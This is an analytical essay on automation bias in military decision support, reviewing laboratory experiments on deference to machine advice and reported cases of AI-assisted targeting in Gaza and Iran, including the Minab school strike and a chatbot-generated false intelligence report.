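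In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues gave sixteen participants, mostly from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, five minutes to plan missile strikes by matching missiles to missions. Participants could do this by hand or ask the computer for a plan, which obeyed all the fixed rules but was usually not the best possible. In one of two scenarios, new orders reversed the missions' priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to plan again.

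The new orders doubled the odds that a participant would use the computer more (95 per cent confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). Performance did not change significantly, perhaps because the computer made up for the lost time. But the orders added work as well as cutting time, and replanning gave participants another chance to ask for help, so time pressure alone may not explain the doubling. The computer never proposed an invalid plan, so the experiment could not show whether hurried planners would have accepted one.

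Participants reacted very differently. Some refused to use an algorithm they knew was imperfect, and they seemed to suffer most when the orders changed. Several participants said afterwards that they should have asked the computer for help but had been under too much pressure to think of it. The participant with the best result in the hurried scenario took the computer's plan and improved one part of it. Time pressure can thus prevent people from using an aid that they must switch on themselves. This problem does not arise with aids that present their labels automatically, as Patriot does.

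In other visual search experiments, time pressure itself caused errors, as people examined less of each image and detected fewer targets. Together, these studies support the view that time pressure increases deference to the aid, but the size of the increase in combat is unknown. None measured a decision like that of the Tornado's attackers, who had at most a minute to question a single label.

### Rare targets

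None of these experiments varied how often targets appeared. Failures occurred in half of Dixon's trials, and half of the symbols in Holbrook's pictures marked enemies. The experiments therefore cannot show whether people defer more to an alarm, ignore it more or simply make more mistakes when targets are rare.

Researchers use frequent targets so that each participant supplies enough correct and incorrect responses to analyse. If trials lasted 30 seconds and only one in 1,000 contained a target, a participant would see one target in about eight hours. Observing 20 responses to targets per person would take more than four working weeks.

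If operators accepted alarms at the laboratory rates, a much smaller share of their approvals would be right when threats are rare. The students in Dixon's experiment were about 2.7 times as likely to accept a true alarm as a false one. With 40 true alarms and 32 false ones, 77 per cent of the alarms they accepted were true. The Iraqi example had nine true alarms and 410 false ones. At the same acceptance rates, operators would approve about eight of the true alarms and 144 of the false ones, so only 6 per cent of their approvals would be right.

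Real operators would probably become more sceptical as true alarms became rarer, but the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar reviewed suggest that they would adjust too little. An operator who has never seen a true alarm cannot tell from experience whether to respond quickly to the next alarm or check it at length.

The laboratory results are also a poor guide to how people handle misses. The students with the miss-prone aid caught 95 per cent of the failures it missed, but they were expecting one every minute or so. A radar operator on a quiet night has much less reason to keep looking.

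### From the laboratory to combat

Most of the participants were students, and money was the main thing at stake. Dixon's participants earned $9 an hour plus bonuses, and the best strike planner won a $60 gift certificate. Real danger could change the results in either direction. Fear of a missile could make a crew quicker to accept an alarm, while the prospect of killing a colleague could make the crew check it more carefully. Holbrook's participants were reluctant to kill even in a simulation.

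Short training is a more predictable source of error. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang had 41 people detect threats with an imperfect aid while doing a tracking task. Compliance, reliance and scores all rose significantly over the four quarters of the experiment. Experiments with novices may therefore underestimate both how much practised operators depend on an aid and how well they use it. The strike planners likewise did better in their second scenario than in their first, which the researchers took as a sign that the training had been too short.

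Feedback probably makes a larger difference than either. Dixon's students saw a green or red screen after every trial, so they could learn within minutes how much to trust the aid. An air defence crew may not find out for hours whether a track was a missile, and may never find out if it holds fire. Holbrook's design is more realistic in this respect than most, and it produced very poorly calibrated trust.

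Recruiting professionals would remove some of these doubts, and experiments using written scenarios have begun to do so with cadets and Israeli personnel. But the scoring has to show when professionals defer to the aid. In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), in which battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons, worked through simulated problems with software that recommends courses of action. The Air Force reported that the software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as people working alone. For a later round, it reported that 97 per cent of the best software's solutions were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the solutions from people, who took about 19 minutes.

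These are the Air Force's own scores, and they compare the best of several programs with people in general. They measure the quality of the software's plans, not the battle managers' ability to recognise a bad one. To measure deference, the Air Force would have to insert plans that its assessors knew to be wrong and compare how many the battle managers approved with how many similar errors they made without the software.

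## Experiments on soldiers' trust in AI target advice

Researchers can measure deference to a machine by giving people wrong advice from it and counting how many follow it. Political scientists did this with the public and then with cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, asking them whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. A separate team asked Israeli military personnel to approve or reject simulated strikes.

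### The aircraft task and the knowledge curve

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. Participants used three features (wing taper, wing tip shape and tail shape) to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. They first practiced on five pictures, with feedback and no time limit. They then had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In the last five, one of the three features was completely hidden.

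After most answers, participants received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", described either as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing. The researchers randomized whether the advice was correct. Participants could keep their answer or change it. In about one in nine trials, participants received no advice and their first answer was final.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who know nothing about AI to be wary of it, and people who know a little to trust it too much because they have seen what it can do but not where it fails. They expected experts to know when to check it. This pattern is a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their own understanding.

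The researchers gave each person an AI background score, B, between 0 and 1. It combined quiz answers, general familiarity with AI, and experience of programming and AI products. For the trials with AI advice, they fitted this equation:

log-odds of changing the answer = constant + 1.289 × B − 1.547 × B²

With other characteristics held at their averages, people with the lowest score had a 20 per cent probability of changing an answer. The probability peaked at 25 per cent for people with scores in between, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the highest score.

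The evidence for the fall is weaker than it appears from these figures. The equation gives 16 per cent at a score of 1, but nobody scored above 0.9, where it gives about 19 per cent. The people with the most AI background therefore changed their answers about as often as those with the least. Few respondents had such high scores, and three-quarters scored below about 0.31. The location of the peak is also uncertain, because it is at 0.42 in the equation but near 0.2 in the simple averages.

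The curve also counts both right answers changed on wrong advice and wrong answers corrected on right advice, so it does not measure overtrust. A supplementary analysis separates the two for people who scored below 60 per cent during practice. As AI background rose, the share of their changes that were corrections went from about half to nearly 70 per cent. This is better evidence that knowledge of AI helps people use its advice well, at least if they are bad at the task themselves.

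Many participants were bad at telling the aircraft apart. The average practice score was 2.65 out of five, and guessing would have given 2.5. People who got every practice picture wrong later changed more than 25 per cent of their answers on AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for those with perfect scores. This makes sense, because someone who cannot tell the aircraft apart has little reason to insist on a first answer.

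### West Point cadets

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets from a compulsory international relations course. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. The main analysis covers AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

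| | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Year of survey | 2025 | 2022 |
| Average practice score | 77% | 52% |
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Predicted rate of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are shares of all the analysed trials, including those with correct advice, in which nobody could make this error. The predicted rates of 8.3 and 18.2 per cent come from a statistical model of the wrong-advice trials alone, so they are a better guide to how people respond when a machine errs. On either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. But the cadets made only 20 such errors, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The model's 95 per cent confidence interval for their odds of following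 wrong advice runs from about a fifth to four-fifths of the public's odds.

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) attributes the difference to training. Kahn and colleagues also think that the cadets' military and AI education probably helped, but say they cannot prove it, because they had no untrained cadets for comparison and the two samples differed in many other ways. Men made up 72 per cent of the cadets and 43 per cent of the public sample. The cadets earned a small amount of course credit, and the public sample came from nine countries. The three years between the surveys also matter, because by 2025 students had much more experience of AI tools and their mistakes.

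The model controlled for AI background, trust in AI, practice scores, age and sex. None of these predicted who would follow wrong advice, which counts against the idea that knowledge of AI protected the cadets. The knowledge curve does not explain their result either, because their average background score of 0.41, on a slightly different scale, is close to the peak of the original curve, where people were most likely to change their answers.

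Another possible explanation is that some of the young people in the public sample may not have been trying, since their practice score of 52 per cent was barely better than chance. Someone who clicks at random changes half their answers and will appear to follow wrong advice whenever the second click matches it. The trials without advice cannot show how common this was, because participants could not change their answers in them. The model adjusted for practice scores, but a score from five pictures is a crude measure of skill or effort.

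The cadets responded to how the researchers described the adviser. They changed 8.5 per cent of their answers for an adviser described as well tested and 4.6 per cent for one still in testing, while the public's rates were almost identical (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). The paper's summary table gives overall rates about twice as high for both groups, so the difference between conditions is more informative than the rates themselves. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as a sign of calibrated trust, but the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong just as often as the other one. The cadets could not have known this, and their response was reasonable, but they were trusting a claim about reliability, as Patriot crews had trusted what the Army told them about their system.

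Cadets changed their answers about as often when the advice came from the human analyst (6.1 per cent) as when it came from the AI (6.5 per cent). The apparent automation bias may therefore be a general willingness to take advice.

The experiment could detect only errors of commission. Testing for omission would have required an aid that normally warned of enemy aircraft but sometimes failed to warn when one appeared. The cadets' low error rate therefore does not show whether they would have noticed an aircraft that the aid missed.

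### Unchanged answers counted as aversion

Kahn and colleagues conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias among both the cadets and the public, and that the cadets were no less averse. Both conclusions depend on how they counted aversion.

The reported total of 516 trials does not fit the paper's statement that the analysis includes only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. Each of the 236 cadets saw five easier pictures, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so about 524 trials had AI advice of any kind (236 × 5 × 4/9). Because the advice was right at random half the time, it would have contradicted the first answer in only about 262 of them. "Aversion" therefore seems to include every unchanged answer after correct advice, even if the first answer was already right and the AI agreed with it.

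Under that rule, a cadet who identified every aircraft correctly would be counted as averse in 50 per cent of trials. Most of the trials behind the reported 44 and 45 per cent are probably ones in which people kept a correct answer.

A rough correction is to assume that the cadets' first answers were right 77 per cent of the time, as they were during practice. In about 258 trials with correct advice, 199 answers would then have needed no change, and the cadets would have rejected a useful correction in about 30 of the remaining 59 trials, or half. The same calculation for the public, with first answers right 52 per cent of the time, gives 304 out of 382, or 80 per cent. The cadets would then have been both less averse and less biased than the public. The researchers had predicted the lower aversion but had set out two opposing hypotheses about bias.

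This estimate depends heavily on how accurate people's first answers were. It implies that the public followed wrong advice more readily than right advice, which seems unlikely, so their first answers in the timed rounds were probably better than their practice scores. If both groups' first answers were right 77 per cent of the time, the gap shrinks to 51 per cent for cadets and 57 per cent for the public. The published totals are not enough to determine whether the groups differed. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

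### Strike approvals by Israeli personnel

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers built a detailed replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting. According to the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, participants in simulated scenarios assessed intelligence from either an AI system or human analysts about a target.

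*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI. The difference was largest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property. More detailed information removed the difference. The study's abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*, makes the weaker claim that explanations reduced aversion. A reader's comment below Schneier's article describes the explanations as three pieces of source data for each strike.

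Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, though he stresses that this is one study with clear limits. The Israeli study also tested for a different kind of bias than the West Point experiment did. It compared approval of the machine's recommendations with approval of human ones, while Kahn and colleagues knew whether each piece of advice was right and so could count errors.

A group can be averse to AI in this sense and still approve nearly all of its recommendations. Suppose officers approve 95 per cent of recommendations from human analysts and 90 per cent of those from an AI. They trust the AI less, but if a quarter of its recommendations are wrong, they are still approving far too many. Researchers therefore need to know the AI's accuracy to detect automation bias.

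The effect of collateral damage also has more than one possible explanation. Participants may have felt that a machine should have no part in a decision likely to kill many civilians, or they may have considered the AI somewhat less reliable in every scenario. Suppose an officer is 90 per cent sure of a target that a human analyst recommends and 80 per cent sure of one from the AI. If a low-risk strike requires 70 per cent certainty and a strike that endangers many civilians requires 85 per cent, the officer approves both targets when the risk is low but only the analyst's when it is high. The gap appears only at high stakes, even though the officer's opinion of the AI has not changed. Under signal detection theory, the officer should also demand better evidence when a false alarm would kill more people.

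### When soldiers can see the target

An Australian experiment measured accuracy and let soldiers see the target themselves. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which actors played people approaching a friendly patrol. Some carried a rifle or other gun, and others carried a camera or phone. The trainees controlled a crosshair with a mouse, as if operating a remote weapon, and could shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had correct or incorrect labels like those from object-recognition software, and others had no labels.

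The labels made no detectable difference to the trainees' decisions. Dobos and colleagues suggest this was because the trainees trusted their own eyes. The experiment divided 972 decisions among three kinds of label, so it could have missed a difference of several percentage points, which would matter in combat. Still, the result fits the idea that people defer less to a label when they have good independent evidence. By contrast, the Patriot crews could see only a symbol and its data, and the Tornado was invisible to them in the dark.

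### Why the accidents look different

Legal scholars and ethicists often assume that officers will approve a machine's recommendations without scrutiny. Shereshevsky objects that these scholars rarely have evidence for this and tend to overlook research in which people avoid relying on algorithms when the stakes are high. The Patriot shootdowns seem to fit the scholars' assumption. The new experiments seem to support Shereshevsky, but the participants' situation differed from the Patriot crews' in ways that would affect their trust.

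Patriot crews had trained on a system they understood to be reliable, while participants in the aircraft task received advice from an unfamiliar source for a few minutes, and half of it was wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found significantly more automation bias when an aid was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A short experiment gives people no time to build that kind of trust or to become bored with checking a machine that is nearly always right.

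In the aircraft task, people had to identify the aircraft before they learned what the AI had decided. This made them look at the evidence first and gave them an answer of their own to defend. A Patriot crew, by contrast, received the missile label along with the track and then had to decide whether to act on it, which is closer to what the Israeli participants did.

The participants also had little else to do. Time was short in the aircraft task, but each person saw one picture at a time and had no radio calls to answer or other tracks to watch. None of the studies varied workload, so they cannot show whether a busy officer would check a label less carefully. The Israeli result is hard to apply to press accounts of officers in Gaza approving targets in seconds, because a person may examine a single recommendation in a study much more closely than the fiftieth in a shift. The participants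 also knew that researchers were studying their choices.

Some overtrust comes from institutions, as the Army's training of Patriot crews showed. Kahn and colleagues accept that procedures could require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, which would cause errors even among people with no personal bias towards machines. An experiment on individual cadets leaves out those procedures and the superiors who enforce them.

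A low rate of deference can still produce many accidents if there are enough false alarms. In the Iraqi example, a 1 per cent error rate gave 410 aircraft a missile label. People who followed wrong advice 8.3 per cent of the time would approve about 34 of those labels. This figure leaves out people who were wrong before they saw the advice. If a cadet's first answer is wrong 23 per cent of the time and wrong advice confirms it, the cadet will end up agreeing with the machine's error in about 31 per cent of cases, or 128 of the 410. The additional errors are not automation bias, because the machine did not change anyone's mind, but they would also destroy aircraft. Error rates from a picture quiz will not carry over to a radar console, but with so many false labels, operators who approved only 1 per cent of them would still make about four wrong approvals in a month.

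### Whether less aversion is an improvement

Rejecting all the advice was the best strategy in Kahn and colleagues' experiment, although they describe the rejection of correct advice as a problem that West Point's training has not solved. The AI was right only half the time, so a cadet who was right 77 per cent of the time alone would have fallen to 50 per cent by always following it. If the AI had been right 90 per cent of the time and its errors had been independent of the cadet's, it would have been right in about 73 per cent of their disagreements. A cadet who never changed an answer would then have made more errors than one who always followed the AI. Whether an unchanged answer reflects good judgement or aversion to the advice therefore depends on the AI's accuracy, which the cadets had no way of knowing.

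The Israeli finding about explanations has the same problem. Suppose an AI recommends 100 targets, of which 80 are valid and 20 are mistakes, and officers approve 60 per cent of each group when given no explanation. The table shows two ways explanations could make officers more willing to approve. All the figures are invented.

| | Valid targets approved | Mistaken targets approved | All approvals |
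|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 48 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 60 |
| Explanation makes every recommendation more persuasive | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80 |
| Explanation helps officers spot mistakes | 64 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 68 |

Approvals rise in both cases, so both would look like reduced aversion, but the officers approve a third more mistaken strikes in one case and two-thirds fewer in the other. The researchers say that explanations led to "more thoughtful evaluations", but approval rates alone cannot show whether officers rejected more of the mistakes. The Cameron University students who learned why an aid might err also relied on it more, even when they should not have.

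Whether an explanation helps an officer catch an error depends largely on what it contains. An officer who sees a drone image, a phone intercept and an informant's report can check whether they agree. But if all three derive from the same phone number, and the system has linked that number to the wrong person, they will still agree and give the officer more reason to approve the wrong target.

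## Reports on AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

Armed forces do not let outsiders test the targeting software they use in war. Most of what is publicly known about how officers used it in Gaza and Iran comes from journalists, whose sources mostly spoke anonymously. In both wars, the software proposed ground targets for people to approve, so any errors would involve people and buildings rather than aircraft.

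### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel's military reportedly used several AI-assisted targeting systems in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings to bomb. A former intelligence officer called it "a mass assassination factory", according to The Conversation. Lavender marks people as targets, and a third system, Where's Daddy?, alerts the military when a marked person returns home, often to a family.

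The fullest account of Lavender is by the journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for the magazine +972. In *‘Lavender’*, Abraham (2024) reported that the software learned the characteristics of known militants and scored almost everyone in Gaza on how closely they matched. He also reported that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war, and that it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants.

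According to Abraham, the army approved the general use of Lavender's lists after intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90 per cent of them correct. After that, officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence or ask why the software had marked someone. One source said that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the target was male (reprinted in Longreads, 2024).

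At 20 seconds each, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts, compared with more than 2,300 shifts at half an hour each. The short check only confirmed that the target was male, so it could not reveal when Lavender had wrongly marked a man. The reported behaviour seems to conflict with the experiment in which Israeli personnel were less willing to approve strikes based on an AI's information than on a human analyst's, though those participants did not have a queue of thousands of names.

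The Israel Defense Forces rejected this account in a statement to the Guardian, which had received the sources' testimony from +972 (Fortune, 2024). The military said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to verify independently that each target was lawful.

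A week later, the Guardian reported on a video of a 2023 talk that casts doubt on the first part of the denial. In it, an officer who led data science and AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described software that had helped find unknown militants in 2021 by their resemblance to known ones. He also stressed that people made the decisions. The video is good evidence that the military had built such a tool by 2021, but not of how officers used Lavender two years later.

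The dispute is partly about terminology, since a database that ranks people by how likely they are to belong to Hamas is also a prediction system. The more important disagreement is over what officers did between receiving a name and approving a strike. The six officers' accounts contradict the military's statement on this, and there is no public record of individual approvals to settle it.

### What a 10 per cent error would mean

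Reports of the sample check usually give its result as a 10 per cent error rate. This could mean that 10 per cent of the people marked were marked wrongly, or that 10 per cent of the people who should not have been marked were. Because Gaza had about 2.3 million residents, the two interpretations imply very different numbers of people wrongly marked.

| What the 10 per cent might measure | What it would imply |
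|---|---|
| Share of marked people who were not militants | 3,700 of the 37,000 wrongly marked |
| Share of all non-militants whom Lavender marked | More than 220,000 wrongly marked, which is impossible on a list of 37,000 |
| Share of militants whom Lavender missed | Nothing about how many people it wrongly marked |
| Share of marked people whom checkers recognised as mistakes, if they recognised only half | 7,400 of the 37,000 wrongly marked |

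The first reading fits both the size of the list and Abraham's description of the check. It would give Lavender a positive predictive value of 90 per cent and a false alarm rate of about one in 600 non-militants. Even at that rate, Lavender would have wrongly marked 3,700 people because it searched an entire population.

Sampling adds some uncertainty. If the staff checked 300 names and found 30 mistakes, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 7 to 14 per cent, or roughly 2,600 to 5,200 people on the full list. The method of checking could matter much more, because staff who relied on the same phone records as the software would tend to repeat its errors, making the measured rate too low.

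The result also depends on what counted as a correct answer. A civilian police officer on the Hamas government's payroll might count as a member of Hamas in one check and a civilian in another. Abraham's sources said that the size of the list depended on how broadly the army defined an operative, and that a broader definition added police and civil defence workers. In signal detection terms, the broader definition lowered the threshold, and an error rate measured at one threshold would not apply to a list produced at another.

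Even an accurate figure for mistaken identity would not measure the share of the dead who were civilians, because an officer could correctly identify a militant and approve a strike on his home that also killed his family.

### What the Maven Smart System does

The United States began Project Maven in 2017 to detect people and vehicles automatically in drone video. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, dates its first use in Iraq, Syria and Somalia to December 2017. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after protests over its role, and Palantir, a data analysis company, replaced it.

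Palantir's Maven Smart System combines several kinds of intelligence in one program, including satellite imagery, radar and reports from informants. Officers plan strikes in it by clicking on targets and dragging them into place. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that it can suggest targets, help rank them and compare the fuel and munitions each attack would need. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes it as a data-fusion and decision-support program and cites senior US officials on its use in choosing priority targets and weapons.

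The system also uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude, though accounts of Claude's role differ. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Albergotti describes a smaller role, scanning and summarising documents.

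"Maven" can mean a classifier that examines images or a planning program that displays data from other sources. According to Pentagon figures published in 2024 and reported by Air Force Times, the classifier identified about 60 per cent of objects correctly, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures combine different kinds of error, so they do not show how many civilian vehicles Maven would label as military. They are also more than two years old.

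Shabibi describes an attack that appears to have been a mistake even though the software's detection was correct. During the 2019 raid on the leader of Islamic State in the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men. The survivor, Barakat, who lost his right arm, said that he and the two men were farm workers driving home. The US military rejected his claim of harm. If he was telling the truth, the mistake was treating the vehicle as a threat.

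### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Iranian state media had announced at 10:15 that morning that schools were closing, but AP (2026) reports that some of the children were still waiting for their parents shortly before the explosions. Casualty researchers at Airwars identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*, 2026). Iranian state media reported 182 deaths.

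The Pentagon has not published its investigation, but in September 2026 Bloomberg described the findings, citing people involved in the review. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) and Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026) both summarise Bloomberg's account. According to both, reliance on AI was one of several causes, along with outdated intelligence and cuts to the staff who assess the risk to civilians, so Erfan's title overstates AI's role.

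The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound, while images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance to the school. By 2018 the images showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, Erfan writes. The US military's records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

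An analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a tool that was not connected to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the entry, The Decoder reports. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual input, and its replacement is years behind schedule.

The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the images used for targeting were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. If that is right, they were recent enough to show the football pitch and the playground, so their age does not fully explain the mistake. Either the analysts did not look closely at the images, or the images were older than reported.

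Maven then included the site among the targets it recommended for the first day. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Preparing lists of proposed targets took minutes with Maven, compared with hours for staff in earlier conflicts. According to Bloomberg's sources, some personnel at Central Command, which ran the war, trusted the recommendations too much. These personnel expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag the intelligence on Minab.

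The Pentagon had also cut staff who might have caught the error. According to accounts of Bloomberg's investigation, Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no such specialist assessed the school before the strike. The Intercept (2026) reports separately that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence went from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year.

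A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but officers could have had longer than that to check each one. Most fixed targets come from lists that the military has compiled over years, and Albergotti's sources said that reviewers would normally look at them again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Assuming that a proper check takes half an hour, reviewing 1,000 targets in two days would require 11 people on duty at all times. Central Command's one remaining specialist would have needed more than 12 working weeks, but a large command could have found enough people for a task of this importance.

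### Stale data, classifier errors and missing checks

"AI error" could describe several different failures at Minab, each with a different remedy.

| Failure | How it produces a wrong target | What reporters found at Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Stale database entry | A label stays in use after the place has changed | Sources for both Bloomberg and CNN describe this |
| Classifier error | Software examines current evidence and gives it the wrong label | No published account describes this |
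| Failure to check | Nobody compares the label with newer evidence before the strike | Several accounts describe this but disagree on how it happened |

The evidence is strongest for a stale database entry, because commercial satellite images show when the site changed. If Maven took the military label from the database, a more accurate image classifier would have helped only if someone had also used it to check old entries. Combining many data sources in one program does not help either if the source with the correction is missing.

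It is harder to reconstruct how the failure to check happened. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN report by Cohen, cites sources who said that senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence on potential Iranian targets was severely out of date. According to the sources, the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab reports that the warnings were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform.

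Bloomberg's and CNN's sources describe almost opposite mistakes. Staff who assumed the site was sound because Maven had flagged nothing made an error of omission. Commanders who ignored a warning trusted the machine's output too little. Both could have happened, perhaps because the warnings appeared in a different program from the recommendations. The warnings may also have been too common to be useful. If 900 of 1,000 entries are marked as old, the mark does not help a commander decide which to check first.

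US doctrine provides another chance to catch such an error through target vetting, an optional process in which analysts check the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder cites a former senior intelligence official who thought it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting for the first day of a campaign. It is unclear whether anyone vetted the target in Minab.

Opinions on the role of AI have shifted as more details have emerged. In March, Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed human analysts for leaving the school on an old target list. They said AI was used mainly to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti argued that software comparing old and new images, or even an internet search, could have prevented the strike. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault,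 though it later added a function to look for such inconsistencies.

The two accounts are compatible if people created the wrong entry and Maven then included it in a list of recommended strikes. Without Maven, the site would still have been in the database, but staff might have proposed fewer targets on the first day or spent longer on each, and the school might not have been hit. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. This is probably true, but a person can make the final decision and still rely on a computer's error, as a Patriot crew did in 2003 when it fired on the Tornado because of the computer's wrong label.

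The military's inquiry has done little to resolve these questions in public. Within a week of the strike, analysts had completed the first two stages of the standard damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible. Cohen reports that by early July nobody had ordered the third stage, a full review of the imagery and other intelligence. A US official told CNN that a separate independent investigation had replaced it. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, report that the investigator submitted findings to Central Command in April and that lawmakers demanded their release in July. The findings were still secret in late November, according to O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

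### The false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, an intelligence report circulating through the US military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). The familiar format apparently made the conclusion look like ordinary analysis.

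The military began planning to intercept the ship. Four sources described the plan to CNN, as quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said that military aircraft were already in the air. Officials called off the operation just before it began, after checking the evidence behind the report and discovering the chatbot's mistake. One source said the report had "almost started a war", which is a judgement about how China might have responded. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

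Unlike in the Minab strike, the AI itself introduced this error, so there was no old database entry to correct. The second use of AI probably made the error harder to notice, because the formatted report may not have shown that its content came from a chatbot. Officers who passed the report on could have made it seem better supported without adding evidence.

The officials found the error by going back to the original intelligence. A reviewer who only reread the report would have found it just as convincing. The officials also had more time than an air defence crew, since a cargo ship takes days to cross a sea. CNN does not explain why they looked more closely or why nobody had done so before the aircraft took off, so it is unclear whether a routine procedure caught the error or someone happened to become suspicious.

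### The triage trap

Most remedies for automation bias assume that officers can see the evidence they are failing to use. In *The Triage Trap*, Eli Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, argues that AI can cause a different problem by determining which options reach a commander. Talbert gives the example of a screen on which software highlights one building while aircraft are running low on fuel. The commander may judge that building carefully but never learn that the software ranked another target, or another explanation of the same evidence, slightly lower.

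In classic automation bias, as Talbert defines it, the commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the machine prefers. In the triage trap the alternatives never appear. A simple calculation shows why the remedies differ:

chance of choosing the right option = s × c

Here s is the chance that the right option reaches the commander, and c is the chance that the commander then chooses it. If s is 80 per cent and c is 95 per cent, the commander chooses correctly 76 per cent of the time. Perfect judgement would raise this only to 80 per cent. Training people to be sceptical can improve c, but improving s requires changing what the system shows. Talbert therefore wants doctrine to specify when software must display competing hypotheses, alternative targets or its own uncertainty, even if this takes longer.

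Talbert says the trap is "not automation bias", but this depends on a narrow definition. Automation bias also includes errors of omission, which can occur when software filters out an option without notifying the user. The practical difference is whether the person can still find what the software left out. The students in Dixon's experiment could look at the gauge when their aid missed a failure, but a commander who receives one recommended target and no raw intelligence has nothing else to check.

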